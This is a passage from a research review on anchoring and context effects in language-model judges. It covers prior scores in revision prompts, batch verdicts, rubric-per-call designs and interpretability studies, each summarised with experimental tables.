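| Gemini Flash | 47.6% | 42.1% | 12.8% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 41.2% | 38.4% | 19.0% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.4% | 45.8% | 35.5% | 51.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 54.5% | 48.1% | 46.0% | 53.4% |

Gemini Flash's accuracy fell from 47.6 to 12.8 percent, which is the 73 percent loss. Guessing would give 25 percent, so many of its answers probably didn't follow the required format. Repeating the instructions brought accuracy back to 43.8 percent. Repeating the criteria before each item is therefore an easy precaution in a long judging conversation, although this experiment doesn't show that it would reduce the influence of earlier verdicts.

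The ordinary chats are more relevant to the question about filler turns. They contained no series of judgments, and the instructions came right before the question, yet Hankache and colleagues still found that accuracy fell by 2.8 to 6.6 points for the four models in the table. For GPT-4o, nearly all of the loss occurred within the first 4,000 tokens, and another 60,000 made no difference. A history without verdicts can therefore affect answers, and the effect can level off early, as it does in Temkit's experiment. This makes it riskier to attribute a judging history's whole effect to its verdicts. However, the models are now several generations old, and a loss of accuracy on science questions differs from a shift toward "yes" or "no".

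### Numeric scores in a running log

Temkit's results apply only to yes-or-no answers. With numeric scores, earlier scores could shift every later score slightly without changing any decision, or they could make a judge use more of the scale. The nearest evidence from 2026 is Marks and Vollberg's finding that models rated wins and losses further apart when they could see their own earlier ratings.

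In a second experiment, the models also made gambling choices, but the researchers left these out of the log so that a model couldn't continue its earlier pattern of choices. Similarly, when a judge gives both a score and a decision, keeping only the scores in the log could help researchers measure their influence separately from that of the decisions. Neither experiment shows whether a high rating pulls the next one up, because the amounts and the ratings in the log changed together.

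### The resemblance to few-shot prompts

A history of judged items resembles a few-shot prompt, which contains several worked examples before the new question. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) showed that GPT-3 favoured the label that occurred most often among the examples (majority-label bias) and labels that occurred near the end (recency bias). If judging conversations worked the same way, a mostly-"no" history would produce more "no" answers, and the last few verdicts would matter most. Temkit's formula and token probabilities suggest the first prediction is wrong, and the position test, though weak, found no sign of the second. The difference may come from the models, since GPT-3 had no training as a chat assistant, or from the histories, which contain full exchanges about clear-cut items instead of short labelled examples. Few-shot research is therefore a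 good reason to test whether a judge conforms to its earlier verdicts, but it isn't enough evidence to assume that it does.

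## A recorded earlier score attached to a new request

In a revision workflow, the history can shrink to a single line giving the rejected draft's score. The old draft is no longer in the context, so it can affect the new score only through that line. Kapetanovic and colleagues ran the most direct test of such a line, and most of their judges gave lower scores when it was present.

### Three prompts and 20 fixed texts

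The judges scored each text from 0 to 5, and a score of 4 or more counted as acceptance. The plain prompt contained only the task, the answer and the rubric. The revision prompt added a note that the answer was a revision. The prior-score prompt added lines like these:

```
Attempt: 2 (This is a revision)
Prior score: 2.6
```

The attempt number ranged from 1 to 4. The random prior scores were all below 4 because an accepted answer would not come back for revision.

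GPT-5.2, which was not one of the judges, wrote the 20 texts, five each for summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. The researchers asked it for competent but unexceptional work and replaced any text that was uniformly excellent or poor. Eight judges scored every text 100 times with each of the three prompts at each of four temperatures. Of these 192,000 calls, 185,271 returned a usable score.

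The texts never changed, so the random number couldn't help anyone predict how good an answer was.

The table compares the prior-score prompt with the plain prompt.

| Judge | Change in average score | 95% interval | Change in acceptance rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.706 | −1.139 to −0.245 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.457 to −0.361 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.326 to −0.221 | −4.4 |
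| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.254 | −0.298 to −0.208 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.324 to −0.150 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.072 | −0.130 to −0.001 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.025 | −0.050 to −0.001 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.009 | −0.054 to +0.038 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores, though for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.3-70B the interval barely excludes zero. Llama-3.1-8B accepted more often, but the increase is within the uncertainty of the estimate. Claude's interval is nine times as wide as GPT-4.1's, so its reaction varied much more from text to text. All eight judges date from 2024 or 2025, so the effect sizes may not hold for current models.

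The effect of the earlier score did not consistently shrink as model size increased. Among the three Llama models, the earlier score affected the smallest most and the middle one least. Temperature made no clear difference either.

The type of task mattered more. Averaged over the judges, scores fell by 0.338 for factual answers, 0.322 for summaries and 0.282 for creative writing, but only 0.047 for code review. The paper doesn't establish why. One possible reason is that the judges were more confident in their code-review scores. Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that irrelevant numbers influence confident models less, whether or not those models are right.

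The drop isn't limited to texts that score near the top of the scale. In 60 combinations of judge and text, the average score with the plain prompt was between 3.0 and 4.5. Scores fell in 50 of these combinations, and the average drop across all 60 was 0.227. Scores near the maximum have more room to fall than to rise, which might still explain some of the overall drop.

### Following the number or reacting to its presence

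The lower averages could mean that new scores rise and fall with the planted ones, or that judges deduct the same amount whenever the line is present, whatever score it gives. In the first case, if an earlier judge mistakenly gave a draft 2 instead of 3, part of that error carries over to the revision's score, and the revision may rank below a worse text. In the second case, all revisions lose the same amount, so they stay in the right order among themselves, but they score too low relative to new texts and more of them miss the acceptance mark.

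Kapetanovic and colleagues looked into this with GPT-4.1, using planted scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 and 3.9. On one summarisation task, the new score rose by 0.267 for each point of prior score. This looks like the mixing rule from the worked example with a weight of 0.267 on the earlier score. The summary averaged 4.245 with the plain prompt, and the four planted scores average 2.475, so the rule predicts

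0.733 × 4.245 + 0.267 × 2.475 = 3.77

The actual average was 3.82, so anchoring on the number can account for the whole drop on this task. The fitted line also implies that a prior score of 3.9 would barely lower the new score.

The other test, on a creative-writing task, seems to show the opposite. The researchers recorded the probability of each possible first digit of GPT-4.1's score. With the plain prompt, "5" had a probability of 0.926 and "4" had 0.074. With the prior-score prompt, "4" had a probability of 1.000, and changing the prior score from 1.0 to 3.9 made almost no difference. They call this a threshold-like response, in which adding the prior-score line changes the score but the number in it matters little.

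However, GPT-4.1 could give decimal scores, and the first digit is the same for 4.0 and 4.9. The text averaged 5.00 with the plain prompt and 4.358 with the prior-score prompt, so there must have been decimals after the "4". Under the mixing rule with a weight of 0.25, the four planted scores would give new scores of 4.0, 4.25, 4.5 and 4.725. All of these start with "4", and their average is 4.37, close to the observed average. A constant drop to 4.36 would fit the digits equally well, so this test can't distinguish the two explanations.

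The revision note alone, without any number, lowered the average on this task from 5.00 to 4.80, nearly a third of the total drop of 0.642. The researchers chose the task because its effect was large, so the size of the drop isn't typical. When they repeated the test with three Llama models, only the smallest showed a similar pattern, with a drop of 0.120.

A judge can also respond to both the size of the earlier score and the lines added to the prompt. When the summarisation prompt included a warning to disregard earlier scores, the slope fell to about zero, but the average still dropped by 0.457. That drop must have come from the added lines, not the size of the number.

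For comparison, GPT-4.1's scores fell by an average of 0.411 in the main experiment, where the random scores averaged about 2. A text that scores 4.2 alone would need an anchoring weight of about 0.19 to fall by that much, and about 0.32 to match Claude's drop. These weights are too high if the revision note caused part of the drop.

### Two missing controls

The experiment includes no high earlier scores and no prompt with the same layout but an irrelevant number. The table shows why both would help by comparing what three explanations predict for a text that scores 4.2 when judged alone.

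| Added line | New scores follow earlier ones | The judge is harsher on rejected work | Any added number lowers the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior score: 1.0 | Large drop | Drop | Drop |
| Prior score: 3.9 | Small drop | Same drop | Same drop |
| Prior score: 5.0 | Rise | No drop | Same drop |
| Batch number: 1.0 | No change | No change | Same drop |

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested only lines of the first two kinds. Their summarisation result favours the first explanation for GPT-4.1 on that task, but the average drops in the main experiment fit all three.

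It is plausible that a model judge would be harsher on previously rejected work, because people are. *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020) reports a randomised trial in which 133 novice reviewers assessed 19 research papers. Reviewers who were told that a paper was a resubmission, but not given an earlier score, gave it an overall score 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale (interval 0.24 to 1.30).

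The nearest evidence on high numbers comes from error counting. In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, Yang (2026) gave six models 123 short passages by language learners, each with three to seven errors. One prompt overstated the number of errors by two, and another understated it by two. Two GPT and two Claude models reported 3.3 to 3.7 more errors when given the higher count than when given the lower one, or 82 to 94 percent of the four-error difference. For two Gemini models, the reported counts differed by about 0.2 or less.

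GPT-5.4 shows the attraction most clearly. With no count in the prompt, it reported about seven errors too many. When given an overstated count, it repeated that count exactly for every passage, so even the overstated count lowered its total. With no count in the prompt, GPT-4o found one real error in a passage, but when the prompt gave a count of six, it reported that error and invented five others.

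Yang's prompt stated that the text had exactly that many errors and told the model to find them, so some of the effect may come from the model following instructions, as Yang acknowledges. The prior-score prompt, by contrast, doesn't tell the judge to repeat anything. Owusu and Feldman also report that models are more susceptible to high anchors than to low ones. If this holds for judges, a planted 5 might raise a weak text's score by more than a planted 1 lowers a good text's score, but the experiments on prior scores haven't tested this.

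The irrelevant number has a closer test. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, asked models to estimate factual quantities after seeing a number 1.5 times too high or too low. One version of the prompt attributed the number to an unrelated random-number generator, and another attributed the same number to a reliable source. Jhang summarises the influence with an index:

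index = ln(estimate after high number / estimate after low number) / ln(high number / low number)

The index is 0 if the number has no effect and 1 if the estimates move as far apart as the numbers do. With random numbers, the index was small for two recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 0.039 for gpt-oss-120b. It was about 0.95 for Qwen3-8B, a small model, so that model's estimates after a high random number were more than twice those after a low one.

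This suggests that a current judge may ignore a number unrelated to the task, in which case a drop after a prior score would have to come from what that score means. But GPT-6.1 Sol could already answer many of the questions correctly, so it didn't need an anchor for them. A judge can't recall the correct score of an essay in the same way.

### Old labels on compliance messages

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested labels as well as scores, using 441 messages from a system that checks messaging campaigns for compliance. People had labelled each message as compliant, drifting or prohibited. An earlier classifier, Llama-3-8B, had labelled 49.66 percent of them correctly.

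GPT-4.1 first re-evaluated the 222 messages that the classifier had got wrong.

| Prompt | Corrected the error | Repeated the classifier's label |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 21.62% | 65.77% |
| Revision note | 22.97% | 65.77% |
| Prior-label prompt, with the old wrong label | 11.26% | 81.53% |

Showing GPT-4.1 the old label cut the number of corrections from 48 to 25. The revision note alone had no such effect, unlike in the creative-writing test. But anchoring doesn't explain most of the agreement with the classifier, because GPT-4.1 gave nearly two thirds of the messages the same wrong label without seeing the old one.

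The other 219 messages were ones that the classifier had labelled correctly. For each, the researchers picked one of the two wrong labels at random and presented it as the earlier verdict. These are the numbers of messages that got each label:

| Label given by GPT-4.1 | Plain prompt | With planted wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 167 | 150 |
| Planted wrong label | 25 | 41 |
| Other wrong label | 27 | 28 |

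With the added lines, GPT-4.1 gave the planted label to 16 more messages and the other wrong label to one more. If the lines had only made it less careful, the extra errors should have been spread over both wrong labels. Comparing the two labels partly makes up for the missing control, and it is the study's best evidence that judges follow the content of an earlier verdict rather than merely react to its presence.

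GPT-4.1 labelled 167 messages correctly with the plain prompt, but it switched to the planted label on 17 of them (10.18 percent). A few of those labels may have changed by chance, but the researchers didn't report repeating the plain prompt, so the number is unknown.

Every label shown in these tests was wrong, so following it could only hurt. In actual use, about half of the classifier's labels would be right. Among the messages that the classifier got wrong, GPT-4.1 made 23 fewer corrections when it saw the old labels. On the other 219 messages, it made 52 errors with the plain prompt. If seeing the correct old label had fixed at least 23 of those errors, showing labels would have done no harm overall. The study didn't test the effect of showing correct labels.

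### When a judge should use an earlier score

The prompts in these experiments presented the earlier scores as genuine and gave the judges no indication that they were random. The results therefore show that the judgments depended on the earlier scores, but not that the judges were irrational. Kapetanovic and colleagues make the same distinction and note that anchors can help human raters whose individual ratings are noisy.

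How much weight a genuine earlier score deserves depends on how noisy both scores are and how much the text has changed. Let σ² be the error variance of the judge's own score, τ² that of the earlier score, and δ² the variance of the unpredictable change in quality between drafts. If the errors are independent and the judge has no other information, the most accurate combination gives the earlier score a weight of

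w = σ² / (σ² + τ² + δ²)

Two equally noisy scores of an unchanged text should get equal weight. If the revision adds a variance δ² equal to twice the noise variance σ² of each score, the earlier score's weight should fall to 0.25. The slope of 0.267 in the summarisation test could therefore be about right for a genuine earlier score of a draft that has since been moderately revised, but a random number should get zero weight.

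An earlier score adds less when both judges make the same mistakes. Averaging two equally noisy scores halves the error variance if their errors are independent, but reduces it by only a tenth if the errors correlate at 0.8. Two language models can make very similar mistakes. In the compliance data, when GPT-4.1 failed to correct one of the classifier's errors with the plain prompt, it chose the same wrong label as the classifier 84 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from choosing between the two wrong labels at random.

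A rational judge would also take into account how reliable the source is. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) tests whether small reasoning models do this, using multiple-choice questions with four options. If a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, its hint should multiply the odds of the suggested answer by 3r / (1 − r). A source that is right 80 percent of the time should multiply them by 12. A source that is right 25 percent of the time is guessing, so its hint should leave the odds unchanged, and a hint from a source that is always wrong should rule out the suggested answer.

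Small Qwen and Gemma models moved substantially toward the suggested answer even when the prompt said the source was right only 25 percent of the time or never. In another test, a hint attributed to the user's dog had about as much influence as one attributed to a friend, though a professor's had more. These models have only a few billion parameters and were answering questions rather than judging texts. Still, the results suggest that a judge may not discount an earlier score just because the prompt describes its source as unreliable.

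Models may also give too much weight to a verdict that contradicts their own opinion. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) compared how much models' confidence changed after advice with how much an ideal Bayesian observer's would. Advice against the model's answer changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as the ideal observer's, while supporting advice had close to the right effect. If judges behave the same way, a low earlier score would count for too much when the revision is good and the old score is therefore out of date.

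Even a fairly reliable source can make a competent judge less accurate. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated how reliable a source has to be before its advice improves the accuracy of each of nine models. The required reliability rose with the model's competence, so the same source could help a model on questions that were hard for it and harm it on easy ones. Anyone designing a workflow that passes on earlier scores therefore needs to consider how good both the old and new judges are.

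Even when a judge uses an earlier score well, a pipeline that treats the new score as a separate opinion can count the first judge's error twice. Suppose the text has not changed, the first score is one point too high, and the second judge would have been exactly right alone. If the second judge gives equal weight to the earlier score and the score it would have given alone, its new score is half a point too high, which is reasonable because it can't know which score is wrong. But if the pipeline then averages the two recorded scores, the result is 0.75 points too high instead of 0.5.

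## Whether earlier verdicts or neighbouring texts carry the effect

Xie and Alanwar edited half-finished batch answers and found that both the earlier verdicts and the neighbouring texts affected the judge's decisions. Changing either one alone changed about as many decisions as replacing the whole batch.

### Editing an answer partway through

The researchers edited the answers of the five smaller judges, using 200 target items per task. Each target appeared in a batch of 25, once in thirteenth place and once in last place. They took the replacement verdicts and texts from a second batch with different neighbours.

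Each edit starts from the judge's own answer, cut just before the target's digit. If the target is c3, the verdict edit looks like this:

```
Written by the judge:  {"c0": 1, "c1": 0, "c2": 3, "c3":
After the edit:        {"c0": 0, "c1": 2, "c2": 0, "c3":
```

The text edit keeps these digits and replaces the neighbours' comments. On the harm scale, levels 2, 3 and 4 count as harmful, so the judge flags the target if the next-digit probabilities for these levels add up to at least 0.5.

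Without any edit, this procedure should reproduce the original verdict, and it did for 97.8 to 99.5 percent of the targets, depending on the judge and the task. Forty of the 50 misses were near ties, but ten were not, so the baseline for every edit is the unedited run rather than the original verdict.

The table gives the range across the five judges on harm and short answers.

| Edit | Decisions changed |
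|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts from another batch | 7–23% |
| Neighbours' texts from another batch | 9–26% |
| Both from another batch | 9–22% |
| Judge's own earlier verdicts, shuffled | 5–19% |
| Earlier verdicts replaced by those the neighbours get alone | 2–12% |
| Earlier verdicts one level lower | 8–54% |
| Earlier verdicts one level higher | 5–33% |
| Neighbours' texts replaced by dashes | 12–41% |

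On average, replacing the earlier verdicts changed about 15 percent of decisions, replacing the neighbouring texts changed 17 percent, and replacing both changed 13 percent. The last figure is close to the 13.1 percent that changed in the main experiment when an item kept its slot but got new neighbours, which suggests that the editing itself does not distort the results much.

Shuffling the earlier verdicts changed 70 to 95 percent as many decisions as swapping in another batch's verdicts did. Shuffling keeps the same set of verdicts, so their average severity can't explain the changes it caused. Those changes depend either on which verdicts come last or on which text each verdict belongs to.

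Replacing the neighbours' verdicts with the ones they get when graded alone changed far fewer decisions. Xie and Alanwar suggest that part of the batch effect may come from the difference between the neighbours' batch verdicts and their separate ones. But they also note that the separate verdicts fit the texts, and so may disrupt the judge's decisions less. This edit probably also changes fewer digits, since a judge usually reaches the same decision on an item alone and in a batch.

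### Which way the target moves

Anchoring predicts that lowering the earlier verdicts will lower the target's verdict, and contrast predicts that it will raise it. Xie and Alanwar report flip rates for these edits but not the direction of the flips. Some of the rates are too high for contrast alone to explain.

Lowering the earlier verdicts by one level changed 54 percent of Granite's decisions on the short answers. In ordinary batches, Granite marks 59 percent of these answers "correct", the highest verdict, so at most the other 41 percent could have moved up. At least 13 percent of the decisions must therefore have moved down from "correct", as anchoring predicts.

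More extreme edits, which set every earlier verdict to the lowest or the highest level, show a clearer pattern. These are the results on harm for the four judges whose flagging rates on the same comments are available:

| Judge | Comments flagged in ordinary batches | Changed, all earlier verdicts lowest | Changed, all earlier verdicts highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 31% | 25% | 54% |
| Granite | 43% | 32% | 50% |
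| GLM-4 | 48% | 53% | 40% |
| Qwen3-4B | 60% | 62% | 28% |

Under anchoring, the lowest verdicts can only unflag comments, so they should change more decisions for judges that flag more. The highest verdicts can only flag comments, so they should change more decisions for judges that flag less. Both columns follow this pattern. Under contrast alone, the highest verdicts could change at most 31 percent of Gemma-4's decisions, and the lowest could change at most 40 percent of Qwen3-4B's. The observed percentages were well above these limits.

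The flagging rates come from all 2,000 comments and the edit results from only 200, so differences of a few points mean little. The calculation also doesn't rule out some contrast alongside the anchoring. A judge would hardly ever write 24 identical harsh verdicts itself, so Xie and Alanwar do not base their conclusions on the extreme edits. For most judges, the flip rates after the milder edit are consistent with an effect in either direction. Counting upward and downward changes separately would settle which direction it is.

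### Repeating digits or learning a standard

A judge might follow earlier verdicts because language models tend to continue patterns, which makes another 0 more likely after a run of 0s. Or it might infer from them how strict the scale is.

The edits with dashes help distinguish these explanations. On harm, setting all the earlier verdicts to 0 changed 62 percent of decisions for Qwen3-4B and 69 percent for Qwen3-8B, compared with the unedited run. Also replacing the neighbours' comments with dashes lowered these figures to 13 and 10 percent. Replacing the comments but keeping the original verdicts changed 15 and 12 percent. The two conditions with dashes can therefore differ on at most 28 percent of decisions for Qwen3-4B and 22 percent for Qwen3-8B.

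A row of 0s had much less influence beside dashes than beside real comments. This difference makes more sense if the judge treats each verdict as a judgment of its text, because a 0 is correct for an empty comment and gives no evidence of how strict the scale is. We would not expect the difference if the judge were simply repeating digits.

The comparison is less clear for other judges. Replacing the comments with dashes already changed 41 percent of Gemma-4's harm decisions, so the effect of the verdicts is hard to isolate.

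### Why the two channels do not add up

In every combination of judge and task, swapping both channels changed fewer decisions than the sum of the two separate swaps. In seven of the ten combinations, it changed fewer than either swap alone. An invented example shows how this can happen. The numbers are the probability that the judge flags one comment:

| | Verdicts from batch A | Verdicts from batch B |
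|---|---|---|
| Texts from batch A | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Texts from batch B | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Swapping the texts in batch A lowers the probability by 0.30, and swapping the verdicts lowers it by 0.35. Swapping both leaves it at 0.85, because the texts and verdicts match again. If the two effects added up, the probability would fall to 0.25 and the judge would no longer flag the comment.

Some failures to add up could occur simply because probabilities can't go above 1. After one upward push, a second may have little effect even if the two add up on some hidden scale. But this can't explain the example, where batch B's texts lower the target's probability beside A's verdicts and raise it beside B's. If the effects added up on such a scale, the texts would push the target in the same direction whichever verdicts accompanied them.

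Xie and Alanwar looked for this pattern in 3,991 cases, each with one target, one slot and one judge. In 349 of them (8.7 percent), both matching combinations were more than 0.2 above or more than 0.2 below both mismatched ones. By their estimate, numerical errors could explain about 60 of these cases, or 115 under pessimistic assumptions. In 95 percent of the 349 cases, the mismatched combinations were closer to 0.5, meaning that the judge was less certain. Both mismatched combinations gave one decision and both matching ones the other in only 1.8 percent of all 3,991 cases.

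The uncertainty probably arises because mismatched verdicts no longer show a consistent standard. After the swap, a friendly comment may have a 3 and a threat a 0. If the judge infers what the digits mean from the earlier pairs, its examples now contradict each other.

The researchers also measured how strongly the channels interact across all cases. Let p be the probability of a positive decision, with the first letter showing which batch the texts come from and the second the verdicts. The interaction is

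J = p(BB) − p(BA) − p(AB) + p(AA)

which is 0.85 − 0.60 − 0.55 + 0.90 = 0.60 in the example. If the channels added up, J would always be zero. Suppose instead that the four contexts have nothing to do with each other, so that each gives an independent probability with variance σ². A single swap is then the difference between two such values and has an average square of 2σ². J combines four values and has an average square of 4σ², twice as much. The measured ratio was between 1.8 and 2.6 in nine of the ten combinations, and 0.7 for Gemma-4 on short answers.

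For these judges, changing only the verdicts or only the texts has almost the same effect as drawing a new batch, so it is impossible to assign the verdicts a fixed share of the batch effect, such as 40 percent. The experiment covers only small judges that return a digit without an explanation. A judge that explains each verdict before moving on might rely on earlier verdicts differently.

### Where models process an anchor

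Other researchers look for anchoring inside the model. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which updates a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In activation patching, researchers copy some activations from one run into another and check how the output changes.

Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, used this method on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. They chose ten estimation questions on which the model had shown anchoring. In six, the model first answered whether a quantity was higher or lower than a given number, then estimated the quantity. In the other four, an irrelevant number came before the question, as in "The slot machine stopped on 114."

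Each test had three runs. The first processed the question normally and saved the activations. The second added random noise to the input for important tokens, such as the anchor and the subject of the question. The third kept the noise but restored the saved activations for one token at one layer. The closer the next-token probabilities then came to those of the first run, the more the restored token mattered at that layer.

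On the two-step questions, the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, and they did not clearly matter more than the subject of the final question. The model's own first answer, "higher" or "lower", hardly mattered. Huang and colleagues conclude that anchoring is shallow, meaning that it happens mainly in the early layers.

This result may show only where the model reads the anchor. Once later tokens have picked up the anchor's information, restoring it at the anchor's own position no longer helps, even if the model uses that information much later to choose an answer. Also, the method measures how much the output depends on a token, not whether the estimate moves toward the anchor.

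Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, measured that movement more directly. They turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, one of them the anchor. They compared prompts that mentioned an irrelevant number with prompts that replaced it with a string of X's of the same token length. Then they estimated how much each connection inside four models contributed to making the anchor option more competitive with the correct one.

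The important connections were in the earlier layers in two Llama models but in the middle to late layers in two Qwen models, so the early-layer result doesn't apply to all models. Within each model, low and high anchors used nearly the same layers and shared about two thirds of the most important connections. The same pathways seem to carry an anchor's effect whether it pulls an answer up or down.

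### Inside judges

No one appears to have repeated these experiments with an earlier score in a judge's prompt. The closest work traces other influences on a verdict. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) inserted small errors into news summaries, such as a wrong name or date, and patched activations in two 32-layer judges, Themis and Prometheus. The error first registered in the earliest layers, at the position of the incorrect word. In the middle layers, the information moved to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its rating. The rating became readable only around layer 25 or 26.

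If judges process an earlier score in the same way, the score would matter early at its own position and late at the position of the new verdict. Researchers who each examined only one position could then reach opposite conclusions about where anchoring happens.

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied seven biases, one of which involves a cue that resembles an earlier verdict. The cue was a note added to an answer reporting what other reviewers thought, for example that 92 percent had found it helpful. For each bias, they compared a judge's activations with and without the cue and found a typical direction in which the cue shifted them. Shifting the activations in this direction on a prompt without the cue reproduced the biased scores, and shifting them back on a prompt with the cue restored the original ones. Random shifts of the same size had about a tenth of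 the effect.

Xu and colleagues chose middle to late layers of the models for these shifts. But a note about reviewers' approval isn't a score on the judge's own scale, and they do not claim that the judge normally produces its bias through this direction.

Some evidence suggests that models represent the values of scores in their context. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, a 2026 paper on learning from scored examples, used a linear formula to recover the scores from the activations at their positions, most accurately in the late layers. This shows that the activations contain information about the scores, but not that a judge uses it for its next verdict.

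A direct test would use two prompts that differ only in one earlier score, such as a 3 or a 7 for the same neighbouring essay. Researchers could copy activations from one run to the other, layer by layer, first at the earlier score and then at the position where the new verdict begins. The layers where copying moved the new verdict toward the copied score would show where the model processes the earlier score and where that score affects the verdict. Repeating the test with dashes in place of the neighbouring essay would show whether the same layers respond to the number alone or only when it is attached to a text.

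## What separate calls remove, leave and cost

If each item or criterion gets its own request with no earlier verdict in it, the judge can't anchor on earlier scores. If the request also contains no other item, the text of other items can't affect the score either. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) applies separability to rubrics, meaning that the verdict on a criterion should not depend on which other criteria accompany it. Separate calls trivially meet this standard because each request contains only one criterion.

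Separate calls don't remove every cause of related scores. The judge can still anchor on an old score if the new call includes it, as in the revision workflow that Kapetanovic and colleagues tested. Halo that comes from the text itself also remains, since a judge that scores predictable prose higher will do so in every call. When six of Sunkavalli's judges scored each essay competency separately, about half of their residual halo remained.

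Removing the influence of earlier scores does not guarantee better verdicts, because seeing the other criteria can help a judge understand what a criterion excludes. For example, if a rubric lists vocabulary separately, the judge can infer that a badly chosen word should not lower the grammar score. Only experiments can show whether this help matters more than the interference.

### The advice to judge one criterion at a time

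Stureborg and colleagues recommended scoring one attribute per call, but their test couldn't isolate the effect of doing so. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source toolkit that sends one request per criterion by default, to reduce halo effects and confusion between criteria. The toolkit sends the calls in parallel to save time and uses caching to save money. The paper's experiments vary the order of the answer options, the number of worked examples and the number of judges, but none isolates the effect of separate calls.

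Their test set would suit such a comparison. It consists of 100 synthetic chatbot conversations, some of which deliberately combine good and bad qualities, such as a natural-sounding answer with wrong facts. A judge that relies on a general impression should do badly on these, so scoring the set once in a single call and once in separate calls would show whether separate calls help.

*RubricEval* (2026) finds that separate calls are more reliable than one call for the whole checklist when a judge checks whether answers follow instructions. It suggests that a judge with many requirements to check is more likely to miss one. Such misses could lower accuracy even if no verdict influenced another, so a drop in accuracy isn't by itself evidence of anchoring. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports only small and mixed changes on deep-research tasks, in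 which a model searches for sources and writes a long report. It still recommends separate calls or small groups of criteria when the budget allows.

### Whole rubrics and small judges

The effect is clearer with small judges. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had two judges check answers to medical and scientific questions, using either one call per criterion or one call for the whole rubric. The judges were Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct (3 billion parameters) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Two other small models wrote the answers, so there were eight settings (two judges, two answering models and two subjects). With both procedures, the judge explained each verdict before giving it.

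| Measure | Settings in which the whole-rubric call did worse |
|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference labels | 7 of 8 |
| Agreement between five runs of the same prompt | 7 of 8 |
| Same verdict under strict, neutral and lenient instructions | 6 of 8 |

If the procedures were equally good, one or the other would still do worse in at least seven of eight settings about 7 percent of the time, and the settings aren't fully independent. The reference labels came from a majority vote of three larger models, so the accuracy results measure agreement with stronger judges, not with people.

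The smaller judge, Qwen2.5-3B, more often marked criteria as met when it judged the whole rubric at once than when it judged each criterion separately. This happened throughout the list, but the increase was much larger at the beginning and in the middle than near the end. GPT-OSS-20B's verdicts changed much less.

This pattern is more likely to come from a small judge checking each criterion less carefully when the prompt contains many of them than from anchoring on earlier verdicts. Anchoring should be absent from the first verdict, which has none before it, and should probably grow as verdicts accumulate. Zhang and colleagues group the positions into fifths of the rubric, so their results don't show the first criterion separately, but the overall trend is still the opposite of what anchoring would produce.

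The paper's appendix gives a rough idea of the effect's size by reporting how often two answers to the same question got the same total score. With Qwen2.5-3B on science questions, whole-rubric calls raised this share from 32.5 to 57.0 percent for one answering model and from 26.3 to 63.6 percent for the other. In the other six settings, the change was between −0.1 and +7.0 percentage points. A permissive judge would produce such ties by giving more answers full marks. However, these figures come from training runs in which the answering models learned from the scores, so the two procedures didn't score the same answers.

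A judge's verdicts can be fairly stable even with a long rubric. In *FinResearchBench II* (2026), a judge checked financial reports against around a hundred criteria in one prompt, and 91 percent of its verdicts stayed the same over three runs. Each verdict was a yes or a no, so the rest split two to one, and any two runs disagreed on about 6 percent of the verdicts on average. The judge could still have repeated the same mistakes, and the test doesn't show whether separate calls would have given the same verdicts.

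### Three recent models on nine sets of texts

For more recent models, judging the whole rubric at once makes little difference to average accuracy. In September 2026, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with one call for the whole rubric and with a separate call for each criterion. These models are fast and cheap, but far more capable than a model with 3 billion parameters. Each gave 5,003 verdicts on 1,021 texts that people had already judged, an average of 4.9 criteria per text.

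The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the judge read the whole rubric instead of one criterion. A positive number means the whole-rubric call was more accurate.

| Set of texts | Luna | Gemini | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (students' chemistry answers) | −0.9 | +0.7 | +2.2 |
| HealthBench (chatbot replies about health) | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| ELLIPSE (essays by English learners) | +5.9 | +6.1 | −1.5 |
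| FED-Turn (single chatbot replies) | +3.0 | +0.5 | −1.3 |
| FED-Dialogue (whole conversations) | 0.0 | −2.6 | +3.0 |
| HelpSteer2 (assistant replies) | 0.0 | −4.5 | +2.5 |
| LFQA (long answers to forum questions) | −5.3 | −1.4 | +2.6 |
| USR-TC (replies in chats about a topic) | −1.1 | 0.0 | +1.5 |
| USR-PC (replies in chats with a persona) | −2.7 | −2.3 | −0.3 |
| All nine sets | +1.5 | +1.4 | +0.3 |

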